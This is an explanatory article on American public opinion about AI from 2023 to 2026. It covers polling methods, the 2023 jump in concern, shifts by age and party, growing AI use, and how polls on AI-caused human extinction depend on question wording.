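# American public opinion on AI risk and AI development, 2023–2026

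## How polls measure opinion about AI

American public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) covers what adults in the United States feel about the technology, expect from it, and want governments and companies to do about it. Most of what we know about it comes from polls. Pollsters were asking about AI before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they have asked much more often since. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five national surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. By 2026 pollsters were also asking about data centers, the buildings full of computers that store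 data or train and run AI models, and found that most Americans do not want one near them.

Polls show which way Americans lean on AI more clearly than how their views have changed. Some well-known measures hardly moved after 2023, while others moved fast in 2026. To tell a real shift in opinion from an effect of the polling method, a reader has to know who answered and what the pollster asked.

### Who answers

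Pollsters build a probability sample by drawing people at random from the population, which lets them estimate the sample's error. Pew draws its panel from a Postal Service list of home addresses. It sends letters to a random sample of households, and the adult with the next birthday in each household may join (Park 2026, *Methodology*). Members then take occasional surveys, nearly all of them online. Nobody can volunteer for Pew's panel, whereas people sign up for opt-in panels themselves, often after seeing an advertisement or in return for small rewards. The pollster then weights the opt-in panel's answers to resemble the population.

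The two methods can give very different results. In December 2023, an online opt-in poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth." When Pew used the same wording on its own panel a month later, 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes the gap to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. They tend to say yes to everything, and they often claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because that gets them past screening questions. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026) used four trap questions to identify them. Of 11,114 opt-in respondents, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of the four questions. Removing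 these people improved the data but did not fully correct it.

A few false "yes" answers can badly distort the estimate for a view that only 3% of people hold, but they matter less when opinion is more evenly divided, as it is on most AI questions. Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew's work on methods, acknowledges in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that opt-in and probability-based polls may agree about the opinion of all adults on a subject such as presidential approval. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares both with 28 facts that official sources measure well, such as smoking and voting. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for opt-in samples and 2.6 for probability panels. Among adults under 30, the errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points. Opt-in polls can therefore give a rough picture of what all adults think about AI, but they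 are weak evidence about adults under 30.

Random selection also has a problem, because most of the people selected never answer. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, Pew's response rate is 3%. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that at such rates a random draw gives little assurance of a representative sample, since the people who answer probably differ from those who do not. They point to the 2020 election, when all 81 probability polls in one collection overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote. They also object that Pew's comparison used opt-in samples with crude quotas, and that better opt-in samples exist. Enns and Marshall both work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey, but the 2020 errors are real, and Pew's only answer to them is careful design. Probability samples still deserve more trust than opt-in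 samples for estimating how many Americans hold a given view of AI, though less than their reputation suggests.

A newer dispute concerns survey answers written by AI programs. In a May 2026 talk, *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer cited a study that found signs of bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across several panels, and 41% in one. In *Reply to Westwood*, a response to a related set of papers, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet shown such programs keeping up false identities inside a well-policed panel. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it.

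### Weighting, and which population

No sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If college graduates make up half of a sample but only 35% of adults, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of a person. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote (*Survey Methodology*, 2026). Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster has measured. Enns and Marshall give the example of a survey that too few less-educated people answer, and in which those who do answer are unusually interested in politics. Giving them more weight makes the whole sample look more political than the country is. Polls about AI may have a similar problem. People at ease with technology may be more likely to join an online panel, and none of AP-NORC's variables would correct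 for that.

Polls also differ in the population they describe. Pew and AP-NORC aim to represent all adults. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,001 registered voters picked at random from a national voter file, which is a probability sample of a smaller population. Such files miss many unregistered people, as Mercer notes, so pollsters cannot easily use them to sample all adults. Other polls cover only "likely voters", a still smaller group. The difference between a poll of voters one month and a poll of adults the next does not show a trend, even if the question is identical.

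Roser describes the methods of five of the main pollsters on AI. YouGov differs from the others in that anyone can join its panel, though it chooses whom to invite to each survey. For a March 2026 poll, YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and narrowed them to 1,000 by matching on gender, age, race and education, according to UMass Lowell's *Survey of American Adults Methodology Statement* (2026).

| Pollster | Type of sample | Route to respondents | Example from 2026 |
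|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Probability | Online panel, random home addresses | 5,273 adults, October |
| Gallup, telephone polls | Probability | Random phone numbers | 1,000 adults, March |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | Probability | Gallup's own panel, online | 3,270 adults, May |
| AP-NORC | Probability | Panel from random households, mostly online | 1,165 adults, July |
| Quinnipiac University | Probability | Random phone numbers | 1,397 adults, March |
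| Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania | Probability | Online panel | 1,320 adults, June–July |
| Ipsos | Probability | Online panel | 2,545 adults, October |
| YouGov | Opt-in | Online panel, selected invitations, matching | 1,000 adults, March |

Gallup appears twice because it runs two quite different operations. A Gallup telephone result and a Gallup panel result belong to separate series.

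### How large a change has to be

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would place a result 95 times in 100. For a percentage p from a simple random sample of n people, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). With 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the margin is ±3.1 points.

Weighting widens the margin of error because the result depends more on some people's answers than on others'. The design effect measures this increase. With a design effect of 1.5, 1,000 interviews carry as much information as 667 would in a simple random sample, and the margin grows to ±3.8, according to Langer Research Associates' online calculator, *MoE Machine*. AP-NORC's published margin of ±3.7 for 1,165 people implies a design effect of about 1.7. Not every pollster includes this correction, so two polls with the same published margin may differ in precision.

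A change between two polls has a larger margin than either poll alone, since chance affects both. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, derives the formula by adding the two variances. With a design effect included, it reads:

margin of a change = 1.96 × √(design effect × (p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two results as proportions, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. For two samples of 1,000 with results near 50%, each fraction is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. Their sum is 0.0005, its square root is 0.0224, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.044, or about ±4.4 points. A design effect of 1.5 raises the margin to about ±5.4. Chance alone could therefore easily explain a rise in concern from 48% to 52% between two ordinary polls.

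When two polls have the same margin of error, the margin for the change between them is 1.41 times as large. Gallup (2026) reports ±4 points for its March 2026 telephone poll, so two such polls must differ by nearly 6 points to show a change larger than the margin. Pew's October survey had a margin of ±1.5 points, so two such surveys must differ by only about 2. This calculation assumes separate samples, and if some panel members answer both polls, the true margin is usually a little smaller.

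A change in opinion within a subgroup must be much larger than one in the full sample to be distinguishable from sampling error. AP-NORC's margin of error was ±5.4 points for Democrats and ±8.2 for independents, so a ten-point change among independents from one poll to the next may be due to chance.

Net support, the share in favor minus the share opposed, also varies more than a single percentage, because a person who switches sides changes it by twice as much. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 27% favored an AI data center in their area and 71% opposed it, a net of −44. Franklin's formula for a difference within one poll, with a design effect of 1.5, gives that figure a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Net support would have to change by 9 or 10 points between two such polls before chance became an unlikely explanation.

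About one poll result in twenty misses the true figure by more than its margin of error, just by chance. When a poll shows a change in opinion, Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises waiting to see whether other polls show it too.

This arithmetic assumes random selection, so it does not strictly apply to opt-in panels. Langer quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, which calls margins of error misleading for opt-in samples. The association's code allows pollsters to report a measure of precision if they explain and check the model behind it. Penn State (2026) defends the margin it reports for a YouGov sample on the grounds that it adjusted for the design effect. That adjustment accounts for the weighting but not for any differences in opinion between people who signed up and people who did not,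 so a margin printed on an opt-in poll is best read as a minimum.

### What the question measures

Measuring change in opinion requires a trend question, one that the same pollster asks in the same words and by the same method at different dates. If the pollster, wording or method differs, the gap between two results combines any change in opinion with the effect of that difference. Wording can affect results more than several years of real change, and whether the pollster offers a middle option matters a great deal. Good trend questions on AI are scarce. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among its main gaps. Pew's concern question comes close to the ideal, but in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Although Pew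 reports the results as one trend, comparisons that start from 2021 deserve some caution.

The trend a poll shows can depend on the starting year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of respondents saying AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is well beyond chance, since even with only 1,000 respondents in each year and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for the change would be about five points. But the 2026 share is only one point below the 2023 share, a difference well within that margin.

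A trend can be misleading even when the question wording stays the same, if the sample gets worse. In Britain, YouGov surveys for the Bible Society appeared to show monthly churchgoing rising from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. YouGov later found enough fraudulent respondents in the 2024 sample to shift the key result by a few points, and apologized. But if the same sorts of people decline to answer every year, the level may be wrong while the change is still about right. This is one reason to trust a long series more than any single figure in it.

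Polls on AI also measure at least five different things, which headlines tend to conflate. Concern is a feeling, and Pew's question about being more concerned than excited is the standard example. Expected harm is a judgment about consequences, as in Gallup's harm-or-good question. Views on pace concern whether AI is developing too fast. A policy preference is something the respondent wants done or stopped, such as a law, a pause, or a nearby data center. Issue priority is how high people rank AI among public problems, which differs from how worried they say they are when asked about AI specifically. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll for a news outlet, asked likely voters to pick the single biggest issue facing the country from a list. Someone very worried about AI could still pick the cost of living without contradicting themselves.

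Answers to different kinds of poll questions, and even to questions of the same kind, do not necessarily rise or fall together. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, about twice the share who thought AI did more harm than good overall. Dreksler and colleagues note that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. A rise in concern therefore does not prove that support for regulation has risen.

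### Who pays for the question

A poll's sponsor usually has a say in the questions and in which results are published. A sponsor with a stake in the answer can get a favorable result without falsifying anything, either by describing a proposal in its most attractive terms or by leaving out questions that went badly. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, polled 2,257 likely voters for its *National AI Toplines* (2025), asking whether they trusted AI companies to put enough weight on safety and what worried them more about regulation. The answers may well be accurate, but a reader who knows the source has reason to check the exact wording and look for a similar result from a pollster with no stake in the issue. The same applies to polls paid for by an AI company or a data center developer.

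A sponsor's interest in a poll's result is only a reason to check the poll. The Bible Society had an obvious stake in news of a religious revival, but YouGov's review found that the Society had reported its data accurately throughout, and the fault lay with YouGov, the pollster.

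## The jump in concern in 2023 and the level years that followed

### Before ChatGPT

In 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. Their survey is a useful baseline for American opinion on AI. They described AI as computer systems that do things "that usually require human intelligence" and gave each person five examples from a list of 14, such as translation and disease diagnosis. They then asked whether people supported developing AI. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% were in favor, 22% were against, 28% took neither side and 10% did not know.

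Support was higher among people with four-year college degrees (57%) than among those with a high school education or less (29%). Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less keen on the technology. Respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less severe of 15 global risks over the next ten years.

Even so, 82% agreed that AI and robots "require careful management", and only 6% disagreed. This is weak evidence of how worried people were, because hardly anyone would argue for careless management. Changes in the answer over time are more informative. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues asked 4,000 Americans the same question in January and February 2023, and acknowledge in *Preliminary Survey Results* that it invites agreement. Agreement had risen from just over 80% to 91%, and the share who "totally agree" had risen from 52% to 71%. Both surveys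 used YouGov's opt-in panel. The 19-point rise in the share who "totally agree" is far more than chance would produce, but the surveys were nearly five years apart, so they don't show when opinion hardened.

### Pew's series from 2021 to 2026

The Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement shows much more precisely when the change happened. Pew has asked it six times, always on its own probability panel, and lists all the results in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

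| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Concerned per excited person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 2.1 |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 2.5 |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 5.2 |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 4.6 |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 5.0 |
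| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |

Concern rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew interviewed about 11,000 people in each of those two surveys, so the margin of error for the change is less than two points. Since then, the share of Americans who are concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%. The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is within the margin of error for that change, which is about 2.4 points.

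Roser notes that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Both figures are right, but the ratio had already passed five to one in August 2023. Small changes in opinion also move the ratio a lot, because so few people are excited. It rose from 5.0 to 5.8 between 2025 and 2026 on shifts of one and two percentage points in the underlying shares, which could both be due to chance.

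Between December 2022 and August 2023, the "equally concerned and excited" share fell by ten points and the excited share by five. In net terms, about two-thirds of the rise in concern came from people with mixed feelings and one-third from enthusiasts, though some individuals probably moved in the other direction.

Concern rose by only one point between Pew's 2021 and December 2022 surveys, although a change in the question's wording could have pushed it up a little. The later survey replaced "computer programs" with "artificial intelligence (AI)", which may sound more ominous, but kept nearly the same opening description (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 119*, 2023). The new wording may account for some of the three-point fall in excitement between the two surveys, or it may have hidden a small real change in concern.

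A change in wording cannot account for the 14-point jump, because Pew used the same question and description of AI in December 2022 and August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023). Two later changes in method cannot explain it either. Pew began to interview some panel members by telephone after June 2024, and its published questions for June 2026 no longer include the description of AI. The missing description makes the 2026 result slightly less comparable with the earlier ones, though its effect would have to be sizable to hide a real shift.

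### What happened between the two surveys

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Pew began its December interviews 12 days later. Concern was then at 38%, nearly the same as a year earlier. In March 2023, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. Pew began its next interviews two months later.

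The timing rules out a steady rise in concern over the years before ChatGPT, at least on Pew's measure, and a shift in opinion within two weeks of its release. It doesn't show which later developments raised concern, because ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4, the letter and the statement all came between the same two surveys, as did months of news about cheating in schools and threats to jobs.

In January 2023, between Pew's two surveys, Monmouth University interviewed 805 adults by telephone. According to a list of polls kept by AI Impacts, a research project, 41% expected AI to do more harm than good and 9% expected more good than harm. By then, 60% had heard of ChatGPT or similar products. Pessimism was therefore common before the letter and the statement drew attention to extreme risks. But Monmouth and Pew asked different questions, so Monmouth's result does not show how much of the 14-point rise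 had already happened.

Between Pew's two surveys, concern rose from 31% to 47% among adults who had heard "a lot" about AI and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. The share of adults who had heard a lot also grew, from 26% to 33%, but that growth alone would not have raised concern, because in December 2022 people who had heard a lot were less concerned than people who had heard a little.

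Direct experience of AI probably played only a small part in the 2023 jump. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows that only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT in July 2023. The share who thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more fell from 28% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024. Most of those who became concerned in 2023 were probably reacting to what they had read, watched or heard from others. Pew's data cannot show which stories mattered, because that would require asking the same question every few weeks or comparing people who had come across the letter with similar people who had not.

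The jump in concern lasted through the next three years. A brief scare caused by the letter and the statement should have faded once the news moved on, so either people formed a settled view in 2023 or later news kept renewing the worry.

### The level years

The national figure stayed flat because large changes within groups cancelled out, most clearly among age groups. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

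| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023 concern jumped by 13 to 16 points in every age group. It then rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Both changes are much too large to be explained by chance, even for subgroups. Pew's article is about young adults, and the fall among the middle-aged has received much less attention, although it is nearly as large. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned also fell, from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

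Democrats also overtook Republicans in concern about AI. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean toward. Republican concern peaked at about 59% in 2023 and fell to 50% by June 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Democratic concern rose from 46% to 51% over the same two years. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

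The change of president in January 2025 may have contributed to this. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and people who trust the current government may worry less about AI. Nobody has tested this directly, and it would not explain the differences by age.

During these years Americans also wanted more done about AI. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, along with a separate group of AI experts (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. But 62% of the public had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. By February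 2026 the share with little or no confidence in the government had grown to 67%, while the share for companies was unchanged.

Some opinions still changed during the level years, and not all of them became more negative. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) found that the share of people who would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives rose from 55% in August 2024 to 61% in June 2025. But the share who said AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them fell from 63% in 2024 to 54% a year later. Most of those who left that position moved to "not sure".

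### Growing use

The number of people using AI clearly did grow after 2023. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In August 2024, 33% had used an AI chatbot of some kind. By February 2026, 49% said they used one, although Pew had changed the question from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use".

NORC, the research institute behind the AP-NORC polls, tracked AI use through 2025 on AmeriSpeak, its probability panel. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) puts the share who never used AI for personal activities at 51% in April, 42% in August and 38% in November. Each survey had between 1,090 and 1,245 respondents, so the 13-point fall from April to November is clearly real, though the four-point fall after August could be chance. Over the same months, the share who never used AI at their workplace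 fell from 58% to 45%.

Americans did not become more optimistic about AI as its use grew. The share of NORC's respondents who expected AI to make American society worse over the next 20 years was 51% in August 2025 and 54% in November. The share who expected it to make society better was 37% both times.

The online polling company Civiqs interviewed 10,890 people between late April and late August 2025 and found that opinion of AI worsened somewhat over that period. According to its report *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the share who called AI a bad thing rose from 40% to 44%, and the share who called it a good thing fell from 37% to 35%. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on the world rose from 43% in April to 49% in August, when 18% saw a positive impact. Most of this increase seems to have come from the undecided, whose share fell from 35% to 30%. Two-thirds of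 respondents did not trust AI to be safe.

These figures deserve less weight than Pew's. Civiqs emails its surveys to members of its own online panel, which is closer to an opt-in panel than to a random sample. It then uses a statistical model to estimate daily trends among registered voters, so a shift of four to six points in four months may partly reflect the model or the panel. Its estimate of daily personal use in August 2025 was also much lower than NORC's, at 6% compared with 19%. The two surveys used differently worded questions and covered different populations.

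Still, the Civiqs results can be consistent with Pew's flat line, because Pew asks which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened in 2025 would give the same answer both times. Pew's series could therefore stay level while people who were already concerned became more so. The 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether opinion of AI was getting better or worse, and Gallup's question about harm and good even showed pessimism falling between 2023 and 2025.

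### Why people can use AI more and still worry

Daily users of AI view it much more favorably than people who never use it. In the Civiqs data, 72% of daily users called AI a good thing, against 22% of those who never used it in their personal lives. In a November 2025 NORC poll, 66% of daily users expected AI to improve society, against 19% of people who never used it. Even so, public concern stayed roughly level after 2023 as more people took up AI.

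That expectation assumes that using AI makes people like it. Civiqs points out that liking AI may instead lead people to use it often, or that something else may explain both. If enthusiasts started using AI first, the people who came later already had doubts when they started.

Even if using AI did win people over, the effect would also be small. If everyone who started using AI between April and November 2025 had taken on the views that people with the same habits held in August, according to NORC, the share expecting AI to make society worse would have dropped by only about three points. A few months of bad news could easily cancel that drop. One reason the effect is so small is that many of the new users did not use AI daily, and occasional users were nearly as pessimistic as people who never used it (57% versus 61%).

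Many people are willing to use AI and also worry about it. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 73% of adults were willing to let AI help with their daily tasks at least a little, and 57% rated its risks to society as high or very high. Those shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% of adults must have given both answers. A person can find a chatbot handy for writing emails and still think that it will put other people out of work or make students lazier.

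Pew's February 2026 survey suggests that people distinguish between AI's impact on society and its impact on themselves. Some 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative impact on themselves and 23% a positive one. Pew's main question is about the increased use of AI "in daily life", which is probably closer to the question about society than to the one about personal impact.

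Young adults use AI the most, and their concern has also risen the most since 2023. Of all age groups, they least fit the idea that familiarity reassures people. In NORC's surveys, personal use among adults under 30 rose from 54% in April 2025 to 73% in November. This does not prove that using AI made them worried, because the young people who became concerned may not be the ones who started using it. Pew could check this, since it surveys members of the same panel repeatedly, but its published totals do not track individuals.

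Experience with AI may even add to some worries. Among people who told Pew in June 2025 that the risks to society were high, the most common reason was that AI weakens human abilities and connections (27%), followed by its effect on the accuracy of information (18%). When Civiqs asked how AI was unsafe, the most common answer was that it produces mistakes and false information (21%). People who use AI are well placed to notice both problems. Dreksler and colleagues also report that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it in general but can be more worried about particular risks.

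Finally, some of the growth in AI use may have little to do with enthusiasm, because employers bring AI tools into the workplace and search engines put AI summaries above their results. In February 2026, 60% of adults told Pew that they read these summaries. In June 2025, 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives.

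## Polls on human extinction and on pausing AI since 2023

Pew's question about concern and excitement doesn't specify what people are concerned about. In early April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of those adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned.

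### YouGov's re-test

The order of the questions could have inflated that result. Before answering, people had been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had read the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from the media and social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to the end. It first asked how likely humanity was to die out, then listed AI among nine possible causes. People could also say that AI could not possibly end the human race, and 10% did.

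The result barely changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The earlier questions had therefore not created the concern. But both polls used the same opt-in panel and nearly the same key phrase, so the re-test could not show how people would have answered a differently worded question.

AI, at 46%, ranked fifth among the nine possible causes of human extinction. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity (66%), and as many about a world war. A pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. An act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked below it.

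A quarter of people said they were concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, so some of the concern about AI is probably just as weak. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes in the poll. Naming a danger also seems to raise concern about it. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were later concerned about extinction caused by AI. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific, vivid event more believable than the broader category that contains it.

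Young adults were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% vs. 30%). Pew found the opposite age pattern that summer on its broader question. Young people may worry more about extinction from any cause, since 62% of them were concerned about it in general, compared with 29% of the oldest group. Bogus respondents in the opt-in panel could also produce this pattern, and only a probability sample could show whether they did.

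### Likelihood and daily worry

Elsey and Moss (2023) of Rethink Priorities, a think tank that often polls on AI, point out in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that people asked by YouGov how "concerned" they are might answer according to how likely extinction seems, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel. In April 2023 they surveyed 2,444 adults from Prolific's opt-in pool and asked about likelihood and worry separately.

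In Rethink Priorities' poll, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". In YouGov's re-test, 44% had called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, but YouGov had set no time limit. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction in 2300 could therefore answer "likely" to YouGov and "not at all likely" to both of Rethink Priorities' questions.

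The question about worry covered all the negative effects of AI on people's lives and on society. In their daily lives, 72% of respondents worried about these effects only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more, so worry about extinction alone must be rarer still. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and this expectation was more closely tied to worry than a belief in extinction from AI was. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find harms such as job loss easier to imagine and may feel more able to do something about them.

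When respondents had to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI. AI ranked last of the five named causes, behind a pandemic at 8%.

### The Center for AI Safety statement

A Rethink Priorities survey found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why. In that sample, 31% disagreed.

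Rethink Priorities sorted the explanations of those who disagreed by theme, and some people gave more than one reason. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more, and many of these people mentioned climate change. Twenty-three percent said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. One said that Siri could not even take down text messages reliably. About 9% thought that people would always control AI, and about 9% mentioned its benefits. Only 3% dismissed the risk as science fiction.

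Many of the objections were to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. One person wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Someone with that view could still want the government to reduce the risk, so some of the 26% who disagreed may support action on AI. However, agreeing with a solemn statement takes little effort, and the 59% who agreed include people who had probably never considered the subject.

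In July 2023, YouGov put the same statement to 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that, in TIME's words, favors "a more cautious path" in AI development. Seventy percent agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Part of the 11-point gap between the two polls may come from polling voters rather than all adults, and part from the other questions in the survey. Rethink Priorities also let people say that they neither agreed nor disagreed, which lowers agreement.

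Agreement also depends heavily on who is asked. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement in 2024. Among people who completed surveys before and after a Harvard talk on AI and extinction in March 2026, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. Soares gave the talk, and the audience had chosen to come, so these figures are weak evidence of national opinion. But the surveys do suggest that people new to the subject change their minds easily. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate of the risk after an hour of talk and discussion, and none lowered it.

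### How the same public can give all these answers

In 2023, the share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction by AI ranged from 4% to 70%, depending on the question.

| What people said in 2023 | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% of voters, 59% of adults | AI Policy Institute; Rethink Priorities |
| They are at least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
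| AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| They worry at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects in daily life | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

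The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of existential risks, asked Americans an open-ended question about the most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, allowing up to three answers. About 7% named AI, according to Rethink Priorities.

These results are consistent because agreeing that a risk exists, thinking it likely, worrying about it and naming it unprompted are different things. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century could sensibly consider that high enough for governments to treat the risk as a priority, and would probably tell YouGov that they were concerned. But they would not call extinction likely, and they might go weeks without thinking about it. If asked for three ways humanity could end, they might well say nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

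In another Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite was 5%, on a question that had no deadline and also covered humanity permanently losing control of its future. The public's median was higher, even though few people worried about AI every day.

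More people name AI as a likely cause of human extinction when they choose from a list than when they answer unprompted. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes from a list, and 16% picked AI, about twice the share who had named it unprompted. Rethink Priorities found a similar gap in Britain, where 9% named AI unprompted and about 17% picked it from a YouGov list. Rethink Priorities suggests that extinction by AI may not occur to people until somebody mentions it, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly.

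The limit of three also means that picking one option leaves fewer picks for the others. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats picked climate change. The party difference on AI may therefore reflect views about climate change.

People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. In that poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did put AI there.

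The title's "don't care" goes too far, since people can worry about an issue without making it a priority. But these answers give politicians little reason to expect extinction to decide many votes. Jain, who directs political data at the magazine *The Argument*, thinks this could change quickly if the danger came to seem real.

### Concern from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI could cause the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 39% in a 2024 poll and 36% in December of that year. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, when 16% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

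The ten-point fall by the end of 2024 is too large to be chance. YouGov's June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about four points. The margin for a change between two such polls is larger, and the six-point rise since March only just exceeds it. The three-point difference between April 2023 and June 2025 could easily be chance.

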